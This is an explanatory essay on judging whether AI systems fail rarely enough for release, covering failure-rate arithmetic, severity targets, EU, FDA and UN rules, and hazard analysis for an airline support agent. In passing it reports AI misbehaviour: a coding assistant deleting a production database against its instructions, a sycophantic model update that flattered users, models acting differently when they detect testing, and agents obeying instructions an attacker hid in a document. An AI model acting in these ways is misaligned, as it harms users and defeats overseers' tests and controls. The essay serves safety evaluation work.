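# Evaluating AI Systems for Production: Rare, Serious Failures and the Case for Caution

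## What an evaluation for production has to show

Before a company releases an AI system to users, someone has to judge whether its failures are rare and mild enough. An evaluation for production, also called a readiness evaluation, supplies the evidence for that judgment. The system may be a chatbot, an agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) or a car's driving software. In each case, the evaluator must use a limited number of tests to draw a conclusion about a far larger number of future uses.

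Most test scores that developers publish serve another purpose. A capability benchmark measures how hard a problem a model can solve, and its makers choose the questions accordingly. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions at about graduate level, and the organisers removed every question that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025. That score is useful for tracking the progress of leading models, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o went wrong for its users, hardly any of whom were asking such questions.

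An average success rate on everyday tasks comes closer, but it still leaves out much of what a release decision depends on. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random, and that the average counts a formatting slip and a deleted file equally. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. They also tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years. Accuracy rose substantially, while a combined reliability score, built from measures such as agreement between repeated runs, improved only a little. The result rests on two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and the newest models did break rules less often. Still, it is a reason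 to measure reliability separately instead of inferring it from capability.

How reliable a system needs to be depends partly on whether someone checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who reviews each result, but unacceptable if its output takes effect without review.

### The basic terms

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle customer service, including changing bookings and issuing refunds. A *failure mode* is a distinct way this system can go wrong, such as charging the wrong amount or changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. Each wrong charge is one instance of the first failure mode.

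The *failure rate* is the probability that one use of the system ends in a specified failure. The evaluator has to define one use, which could be a request, a session, a task or, for a car, a mile. This choice can greatly change the rate. For example, if an agent goes wrong on one step in 1,000, and any bad step spoils a 50-step task, then about one task in 20 fails.

*Severity* is how much harm a failure does when it happens. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on certifying large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has five classes of severity, from no safety effect to catastrophic, which means more than one death and usually the loss of the airplane. Rabanser's team used a cruder scale for agents (0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high) and multiplied average severity by the probability of a violation to measure risk. They kept this measure out of their overall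 reliability score because averaging it in would have made an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% look acceptable.

*Exposure* is how many times people will use the system in a given period. Ten complaints about wrong refunds would be alarming after 1,000 conversations but perhaps tolerable after ten million. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore use incident reports that lack exposure figures to study causes but not to calculate rates.

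The *usage distribution* is the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use, and a failure rate always depends on that mix. If the airline's agent mishandles only refunds in foreign currencies, its failure rate will be much higher on international routes than on domestic ones, even if the agent is unchanged. Changes to the system can also affect the failure rate. Pan and colleagues hold that test evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so that a new prompt, tool or model calls for retesting whatever it affects.

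These quantities are meaningless until the evaluator defines failure, and the definition can be contentious. Pan et al. count a system as successful when it detects that it lacks the information to answer and passes the case to a person. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, which is stricter than most benchmarks.

Finally, a test only estimates the failure rate, and the true rate may be higher. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence, commonly 95%. Cautious evaluators judge a system by this bound. If a test finds no failures, the estimate is zero, which is not a safe assumption for planning a release.

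### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Two formulas connect the failure rate to what users will experience. Write *p* for the failure rate and *n* for the number of uses:

expected failures = n × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The second follows from the chance that no use fails. Each use avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so if the uses are independent, all n do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

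Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines, so "three nines" means 99.9% and "five nines" means 99.999%. Both would round to 100% on a benchmark chart. The table shows what these levels mean for a service with a million requests a day, and what an evaluator could expect to see in a test of 1,000 requests drawn from the same usage distribution.

| Reliability | Expected failures per day | Expected failures in the test | Chance that the test shows no failure |
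|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 0.01 | 99% |

The best and worst of these systems differ by a factor of 100 in the failures that reach users, yet the worst one gets a perfect score on the test more than a third of the time. A perfect score is weak evidence because the five-nines system is only 2.7 times as likely to get one as the three-nines system. At 95% confidence, a perfect score does not rule out failure rates up to about 0.3%, which is worse than any row in the table. The evaluator would learn much more from a failure, since the five-nines system produces one in only about 1% of such tests.

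Measuring the rate directly takes far larger samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires about ten million samples. They also tested two small models on variants of a single school mathematics problem, with each model answering by majority vote over 16 attempts. Both exceeded 99.9% accuracy, but their estimated failure rates were 0.0254% and 0.0614%. At a million requests a day, those rates would produce roughly 250 and 610 failures.

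Which formula matters more depends on how severe the failure is. For clumsy answers about baggage rules, the airline cares about the expected number, but for a failure so harmful that one instance is too many, it cares about the chance of any. Even a system that handles 99.999% of requests without failure has a 99.995% chance of failing at least once in a day of a million requests. To have a 50% chance of a day without failure, its failure rate would have to be about seven in ten million.

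The second formula also depends on the assumption that failures are independent. A single faulty software update can make thousands of requests fail at once, and Pan's group cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. When failures cluster like this but their average rate stays the same, the expected number does not change, while days without any failure become more common and the bad days become much worse.

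### Why tests miss failures

An AI system can pass an evaluation and then fail in production because the evaluators ran too few tests, tested the wrong inputs, or saw the failure without recognising it. These problems are easy to confuse because they all produce a good test result, but they need different remedies.

The arithmetic above describes the shortage of samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day. Even if the test queries match real ones perfectly, a test that much smaller can miss a failure that appears in use. Safety training makes failures harder to find in testing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) observes that freshly trained models often produce undesirable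 outputs. Developers then use further training and safeguards to make those outputs improbable. The failures that remain may be too rare to show up in testing but still common enough to show up in public use. The remedy is more samples or, where those cost too much, statistical methods that get more information out of each one.

Testing more samples of the wrong inputs only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and warns that multiple-choice questions, or direct queries to a model that will later work as an agent, can be misleading. If the target is 99.999% reliability, a five-point shift is 5,000 times the permitted failure rate. Standard questions also miss some changes in behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes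 a study in which models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as models without that training.

Developers often deliberately choose test inputs that differ from those in ordinary use. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain that safety tests favour difficult or adversarial prompts. These prompts help show whether a model can fail under pressure, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it will fail in ordinary use. Models sometimes also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The remedy for both problems is to make test inputs and conditions as close to real use as possible.

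A failure is harder to guard against when evaluators already have evidence of it but don't recognise it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had done well on prepared tests and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the update, then began rolling it back within days.

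OpenAI's explanation is partly that its prepared tests covered too narrow a range of inputs. The user trial is more instructive, because real people talked to the flawed model about whatever they liked, yet the measurements in use, such as thumbs-up ratings, could count the flaw as a success. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI lacked a definition of the failure and a *grader* (a person, program or model that labels each output as a failure or not) that could spot it.

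This distinction is useful in practice. When Williams and colleagues tested new models on conversations taken from real traffic, they could largely set aside whether the inputs were representative. They still had to sample enough conversations and use a method sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them.

### From aircraft to agents

The practice of assigning probabilities to failures comes from industries where a single failure can kill many people. Early aviation engineers mostly followed the rule that no single fault may be catastrophic. As aircraft came to depend on more critical systems, the rule became hard to apply by judgment alone, and in 1982 the FAA began assigning numerical probabilities, using values first derived for Concorde. A catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

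That figure comes from simple arithmetic on 1970s accident rates. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, aircraft then had roughly four accidents per million hours, and planners attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. To improve on that rate, they set a limit of one accident per ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed 100 dangerous failure conditions, so the limit for each was one per billion hours.

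Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, assuming the parts fail independently, rather than measuring it over a billion hours of flight. In one FAA example, a fault with a chance of one in four million per flight causes disaster only if a hidden fault, with a chance of one in 250, is already present. The combined chance is one in a billion, but the design still does not pass, because the FAA separately limits how likely the hidden fault may be. The agency also warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. Nuclear regulators developed a similar discipline, and Rabanser and colleagues trace part of their approach to US reactor studies that modelled thousands of potential failure modes.

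Automated driving brought these ideas to machine learning. Software that has learned to recognise pedestrians from examples has no list of parts with known failure rates, so developers rely more on counting events per mile driven, such as a human driver having to take over. They also state the *operating conditions* under which a system may run, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. This approach is harder to apply to language models and agents, because their exposure may be measured in tool calls or hours of work, an update may change their behaviour overnight, and users can type anything.

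The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds. Evaluators of language models use the same arithmetic as aviation engineers but lack the component data needed to calculate a failure probability as small as one in a billion. They therefore have to get most of their evidence by observing the whole system at work.

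## Why operators and regulators ask for broad coverage, and how targets are set

Before evaluators observe a system at work, someone has to decide which failures matter and how rare each must be. Operators (the companies that put a system into use) and regulators both tend to want broad *coverage*, meaning that the evaluation examines many failure modes and many of the situations where they could occur. They share some reasons for wanting this, but their interests also differ.

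### Why a good average is not enough

If an airline's support agent permanently deletes the wrong customer's account, that customer gains nothing from the millions of sessions that went well. For small failures, the airline can reasonably look at the average, because a confusing answer may waste two minutes of one customer's time while a quick answer saves another customer five. Such gains can't offset injuries or deaths, especially when the people harmed never chose to use the system. A pedestrian, for example, gets little benefit from a robotaxi's low fares. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's rules for approving driverless vehicles, accordingly forbids manufacturers to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below the lives of those inside.

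Legal liability also depends on individual cases. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's website chatbot had given that passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Official approval doesn't transfer responsibility. Under the EU's driverless-vehicle rules, an authority can accept a vehicle's *residual risk* (the risk that remains after all known fixes and safeguards), but the manufacturer stays responsible for the driving system's safety throughout its lifetime.

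Rare failures matter more as fleets grow. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, private robotaxi fleets in China and the US reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and the International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis in major cities by 2035. If a fleet of 8,000 had one serious crash a year, the forecast fleets would have roughly 90 to 375 a year, assuming the same failure rate and driving per vehicle.

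Every copy of an AI system also has the same flaws. If a robotaxi company's software misjudges cyclists at dusk, every car in its fleet does too, whereas a human driver who misjudges them endangers only the people that driver meets. Similarly, a message that tricks one copy of a support agent into paying a false refund will probably work on the others, and attackers can share it online within hours. One fix can also protect every user, so finding a flaw before release becomes more valuable as the number of copies grows.

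### Where operators' and regulators' interests differ

Operators lose revenue while they test, and a competitor may release first. They have the strongest reason to look for failures that would lose them money or customers. Regulators also have to consider people who are not customers and the combined effect of many companies' decisions. Suppose 50 airlines use agents built on the same model, and each accepts one wrongful account deletion a year. A single deletion looks like bad luck to each airline, but a regulator that collects reports from all of them sees about 50 a year and may find a common cause.

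Operators know far more about their systems than regulators do. The EU's vehicle-approval authorities, for example, cannot repeat a manufacturer's whole test programme, so they examine its documents and verify them with targeted spot checks and tests. A regulator in this position has reason to ask for evidence on many situations, including those where the manufacturer expects no trouble.

Companies worry that such requests will become excessive or unpredictable. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, which profit from earlier approval, but patients also lose if strict targets delay a useful device. Both sides largely agree that rules should be uniform.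 Carmakers feared that different national rules would keep a vehicle developed for one market out of others, and this concern helped motivate the UN's new rules on automated driving.

### What the rules required in December 2026

Most of the main rules on AI in the EU, the US and the UN system require a process for finding and controlling risks, but none sets a binding maximum failure rate. The EU's driverless-vehicle regulation also sets numerical requirements for particular traffic situations.

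The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on providers of *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, while Annex I concerns AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under Article 9, providers must manage risks throughout the system's life and judge the residual risk acceptable. Before release, they must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). Providers therefore need a numerical threshold, but the Act does not specify its value.

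The European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until good ones exist, two providers of similar systems could declare quite different levels and each call its own appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

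Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both new dates appear in the current text of *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An airline's support agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case, so the airline would have to choose its own targets.

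The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that uses AI. Its guidance on what developers should submit for approval, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for the fiscal year that ended in September, but does not seem to have published it. A related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. It covers plans in which a developer describes future changes to an AI device and how it will test them, so that the FDA can authorise the changes in advance. Both documents contain recommendations about evidence and process, but neither sets a general limit on failure rates.

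Generative AI fits this system badly because its inputs are open-ended. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which is not even draft guidance. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises its proposals. The FDA would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It considers testing every conceivable input impractical and is exploring an approach similar to the training and licensing of doctors. Developers would first run broad benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm the device's performance under real or realistic clinical conditions.

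The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a flawed device that passes its test endangers patients in every clinic that installs it, whereas a careless doctor who passes a licensing exam endangers only that doctor's patients.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the discussion paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. This tradeoff makes sense for frequent, mild errors, which monitoring would soon reveal, but it is much riskier for rare, severe ones because the first evidence may be a patient's death.

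On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes common vehicle standards, approved the newest rules, which cover automated driving. The requirements are identical under two international agreements, from 1958 and 1998. A manufacturer whose vehicle meets them in one country in the 1958 agreement will be able to sell it in the others without further controls. The US, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

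The rules did not yet bind manufacturers in December 2026, although press reports described them as adopted. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, to the member countries. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under the 1998 agreement, each country has to start its own process for adopting the rules. A country can decide against them if it explains why, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

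The UN rules centre on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, notes that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

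The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles, which covers vehicles such as shuttles in a set area, gives more specific numbers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) updated it in March 2026. In the 2022 text, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

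For a car that cuts in ahead, the regulation's limit depends on how quickly the automated vehicle can stop closing the gap:

minimum time to collision = v / (2b) + r + t / 2

Here v is the closing speed, b the braking deceleration, r the delay before braking starts, and t the time the brakes take to reach full force. For v = 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), b = 6 m/s², r = 0.1 seconds and t = 0.3 seconds, the result is 1.64 seconds. If the other car leaves at least that much time, and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision.

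These numbers set how difficult a situation the vehicle must handle, but not how rarely it must fail over a year of driving. For the overall failure rate, the European Commission lets manufacturers define their own *acceptance criteria* (conditions, fixed before testing, that a system must meet to be released). A footnote in the 2022 text gives an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

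The same regulation also illustrates broad coverage by requiring manufacturers to consider ordinary traffic, dangerous situations and faults in the vehicle itself. For dangerous situations, a list of past accidents is not enough, because manufacturers should include foreseeable values of conditions such as weather or speed even if no database has recorded them.

### Ranking failures by severity

The rules don't specify most target rates, so operators have to derive their own. They can start by sorting failures into severity classes, each with its own limit. A single limit for all failures would be either too strict for confusing answers or too lenient for deleted accounts.

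In aviation, FAA guidance sets limits on how often failures may occur, and each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. The limit is about one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure condition, which may cause distress or injuries. It is one in ten million for a "hazardous" condition, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and one in a billion for a catastrophic one.

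One in a billion is the average probability per flight hour of *each* catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is not the permitted crash rate for the whole aircraft, which has many such conditions.

An airline could build a similar scale for its support agent. The numbers below are illustrative and assume ten million sessions a year.

| Severity | Example | Tolerable number a year | Target rate per session |
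|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Permanently deletes the wrong account | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| Serious | Books the wrong date, so the customer misses a flight | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moderate | Charges the wrong amount, later corrected | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Minor | Gives a confusing answer about baggage | 500,000 | 1 in 20 |

The class should reflect the worst realistic outcome, including whether anyone can reverse it. If the airline keeps deleted accounts for 30 days and can restore them, most wrongful deletions drop to serious or moderate failures. This simple design change may improve safety more than a long effort to make the agent more accurate.

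### Choosing a reference

Evaluators need to justify the tolerable numbers in the table. They can compare the system with people who do the same work or with its previous release, or they can set an absolute limit.

A human benchmark is attractive because people already accept the risk of human work, but its meaning depends on which humans the evaluators choose. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable service. Actual drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver is probably stricter. Two manufacturers could still derive different targets from the UN standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They could use data on a reference group of drivers, a description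 of careful behaviour or a mixture, and the guidance would treat no approach as better by default.

For support work, a human benchmark may be too lenient. If the airline's staff wrongly delete one account per 200,000 sessions, an agent with the same error rate would wrongly delete 50 a year. The airline might accept scattered mistakes by hundreds of employees but not 50 deletions by one piece of software, since they could all have the same cause. The comparison is also unfair if staff handle the difficult cases while the agent gets the routine ones.

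The previous release is often the easiest to compare against, because the operator has records of how it performed in use. This comparison isn't possible for a first release, however, and it allows any flaw in the old version to remain. It can also allow a slow decline. If each release is allowed a failure rate 5% higher than the last, ten releases can raise the rate by 63%.

An absolute limit avoids these problems because it does not depend on how well anyone performs now. Aviation's limits are absolute, as is the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, although the Commission derived it from current accident data. A limit per hour still allows more deaths as use grows. If each robotaxi operates ten hours a day, the EU rate amounts to about three deaths a year for 8,000 robotaxis and about 1,100 for three million. The larger number may be acceptable if human drivers would have killed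 more people over the same hours, but a regulator should make that judgment openly, since a small-looking rate can hide it.

### Dividing the tolerable number by exposure

Once the airline has chosen a tolerable number of events, the target follows from a division:

target failure rate = tolerable number of events / exposure

If the airline accepts at most one wrongful account deletion a year and expects ten million sessions a year, the target is one in ten million per session. If it expects traffic to double, it should set the target at one in 20 million from the start. Otherwise, an agent that only just meets the target will exceed the yearly limit as traffic grows.

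The airline also has to decide what "at most one a year" means. A rate of one in ten million gives an average of one deletion a year. If deletions are independent, there is a 37% chance of none in a given year, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. If the airline wants a 95% chance of staying at one or below, the rate can be no higher than about one in 28 million. Whoever sets a target should therefore specify whether it limits the average number of failures a year or the chance of exceeding a given number in any one year.

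An average also doesn't show whether failures are clustered. Suppose a faulty update has a 1% chance each year of wrongly deleting 100 accounts. That averages one deletion a year, which uses up the whole allowance, yet in most years the airline would see nothing wrong. For flaws that many sessions share, a separate limit on how many accounts the agent can delete in an hour would be more useful than a stricter average.

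When several failure modes lead to the same harm, they share one allowance. The agent might confuse two customers, misread a request, obey an instruction an attacker hid in a document, or repeat a deletion after a software error. If the airline divides the allowance equally among these four, each may occur only once in 40 million sessions. Aviation planners did the same when they divided one limit among 100 failure conditions. The method works only if the list is reasonably complete, because an unlisted failure mode has no share of the allowance.

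Changing the definition of exposure can make the target easier to test. If customers ask to close an account in only 10,000 of the ten million sessions, the same limit becomes one wrongful deletion per 10,000 such sessions. This change is legitimate only if the agent cannot delete accounts in any other session. The airline can ensure that by withholding the deletion tool until a customer has asked to close an account and passed an identity check.

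Safeguards can relax the target for the agent in a similar way. If a separate check stops 99% of wrongful deletions, the agent can attempt one in every 100,000 sessions and the system will still meet its limit. The check has to stop 99% of the wrongful deletions this agent actually attempts. A check that uses the same model may misread the same requests and so miss far more than 1%.

### Fixing the target before the test

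Evaluators should write down the target, the definition of failure and the usage distribution before they see any results. Otherwise they can adjust these until the system passes. A team under pressure to release can do this without being dishonest, because there is often a plausible argument for treating an awkward result as a special case or a minor failure.

Repeated testing causes a related problem. Suppose an inadequate system has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team makes only trivial changes after each failure and retests with fresh samples, the chance that the system passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The plan therefore needs rules for retesting too. The AI Act's "prior defined" wording will legally require providers of high-risk systems to set targets in advance, but providers choose those targets themselves, so setting them early does not guarantee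 that they will be demanding.

A single rate is seldom enough to decide whether to deploy a system. Waymo, for instance, uses twelve acceptance criteria for its robotaxis. Writing down several criteria in advance also prevents a team from using a good result on one to excuse a bad result on another.

### The objection of false precision

Critics of numerical targets can object that "one in ten million" looks scientific but is based on guesses. Nobody can show that one wrongful deletion a year is acceptable and two are not, and the forecast of ten million sessions may be badly wrong. Aviation's target of one in a billion also relied on rough assumptions. In addition, a test of ordinary size cannot distinguish the target rate from one 100 times higher. A precise figure may give managers more confidence than the evidence supports, or lead them to neglect failures that are hard to count.

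The usual reply is that an airline that releases its agent without a stated target has still accepted some rate of wrongful deletions, but nobody can examine or challenge that choice. With a stated figure, a critic can ask why the airline tolerates one wrongful deletion a year, or what happens if traffic doubles. The figure can also change the design. If the airline sees that it cannot test for one failure in ten million sessions, it has a reason to restrict the deletion tool or make deletions reversible before releasing the agent.

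This reply is convincing for the choice of a target, which expresses how much harm the operator will tolerate. It does not justify a claim that the system has *met* the target, which needs evidence about the actual failure rate, so the objection is much stronger there. An operator can reduce the danger by stating targets to the nearest power of ten, publishing the assumptions behind them and reporting the upper confidence bound on the failure rate next to the target. If that bound is 1,000 times the target, the operator has not shown that the agent is safe enough to delete accounts on its own, however carefully the operator chose the target.

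## Listing the ways a system can fail and estimating what the list misses

The airline can set targets only for failure modes that somebody has listed, and evaluators probably won't test for any others. So they need a systematic way to build the list and an estimate of how much is still missing from it.

The work usually starts with *hazard analysis*, a structured search on paper for ways the system could cause harm. It costs less than testing, and engineers can begin it while they are still designing the system.

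### Working upward from the components

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists a system's components, asks how each could fail, and traces how that failure would affect the whole system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) therefore classes it as a bottom-up method. Analysts traditionally score each failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how easy it is to detect, then use the scores to decide what to fix first.

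An agent has fewer physical parts than an aircraft but still has components. *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents* (2024) sorts agent defects into eight types, which cover calls to the model, the use of tools, the execution of plans, and memory. One type arises when the surrounding program can't interpret the model's output. For the airline's support agent, an FMEA might include these rows:

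| Component | How it can fail | Effect | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads "stop the newsletter" as a request to close the account | Deletes an account the customer wanted to keep | Confirmation by the customer |
| Output parser | Drops the last digit of an amount | Refunds €12 instead of €120 | Comparison with the ticket price |
| Refund tool | Pays, but times out before reporting success, so the agent tries again | Pays the customer twice | A unique number for each refund |
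| Memory | Keeps a booking number from an earlier conversation | Changes a stranger's booking | An identity check for each booking |

A full analysis can produce hundreds of rows, and a running system can produce thousands of warnings, so evaluators have to rank them. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to do this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on synthetic documents and sorted the findings by severity. They then used fixed rules to send 10,210 marginal findings to automated tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which cut the number needing human review by a factor of 43.

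The researchers also planted errors in some documents, but their monitors could not distinguish those runs from clean ones because defects in how the agent's stages fitted together masked the signal. The test used one immature system and no production data, so the figures may not carry over to better agents. But it illustrates how any list of failures organised by component may miss those that arise from the connections between components.

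### Working downward from unsafe actions

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which every component worked as specified. One is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated the false signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

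System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find such problems. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, models which parts of the system control which others, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could happen. A control action is a command such as "shut down the engines" or "delete this account". *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways it can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe command, gives a command too early or too late, or stops a command too soon or continues it too long.

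These become concrete questions for the airline's deletion command. Could the agent tell a customer that an account is closed without sending the command, leaving the customer's saved card on file? Could it delete the wrong account? Could it delete an account before paying a refund that depends on it? Could it stop halfway, with the profile gone but the bookings still active?

The last step is to explain how such an action could happen. Suppose a traveller whose employer paid for the ticket asks the agent to close "my account". The identity check correctly confirms that the caller is the traveller on the booking. The booking system correctly returns the account linked to that booking, which is the employer's. The deletion tool then deletes that account. An analyst who only asks how each component can break would probably miss this failure, because every component worked. The remedy is a rule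 that the agent may delete an account only if the identity check has confirmed that the caller is the account's holder.

Working through every command this way is tedious, but language models can help. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied a similar checklist to a system in which language models call other software, and found models effective at exploring the possibilities systematically. People still have to review the results, especially if the agent runs on the same model that produced them.

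Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, along with many more, and at much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so she is not a neutral judge of it. FMEA is still a natural way to find unreliable parts. According to slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, FMEA covers parts that are unreliable but not unsafe, while STPA covers behaviour that is unsafe but not unreliable. The airline has reason to use both, because a double refund caused by a timeout and the deletion of an employer's account are both worth preventing.

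### Turning hazards into test scenarios

Evaluators turn a hazard into a test by specifying a situation and the correct outcome. For the employer's account, they need a booking, a caller, a request and a rule that the agent should refuse or pass the case to a person.

The operating conditions limit which situations evaluators have to cover. If the airline approves the agent only for English and Spanish, evaluators don't need to test whether it can process a refund in Polish. But customers will still write in Polish, so evaluators should test what the agent does when that happens.

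Many failures appear only when conditions coincide. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, so evaluators often settle for *pairwise coverage*, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Take three conditions with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Language | Request | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Refund | Account holder |
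| 2 | English | Close account | Someone else |
| 3 | Spanish | Refund | Someone else |
| 4 | Spanish | Close account | Account holder |

If the agent mishandles every closure request from someone other than the account holder, test 2 can reveal it. If the agent mishandles these requests only when they are in Spanish, all four tests can pass, because no test combines all three conditions. Higher-order coverage addresses this by requiring every combination of three conditions, or of four, to appear in at least one test.

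The savings grow with the number of conditions. For *k* conditions with *v* values each, the number of *t*-way combinations to cover is:

(number of ways to choose t of the k conditions) × v^t

With five conditions and four values each, there are ten ways to choose two conditions and 16 value pairs for each choice, which makes 160 pairs. Each test covers ten of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a well-designed set of 16 is enough. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

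| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 160 | 16 |
| Every triple | 640 | 64 |
| Every set of four | 1,280 | 256 |
| All five together | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Twenty such conditions have about a trillion possible combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover every pair. An evaluator who tests only pairs is relying on most failures depending on only one or two conditions. For the most severe failure modes, it is safer to test combinations of three or more, at least among the conditions that plausibly interact.

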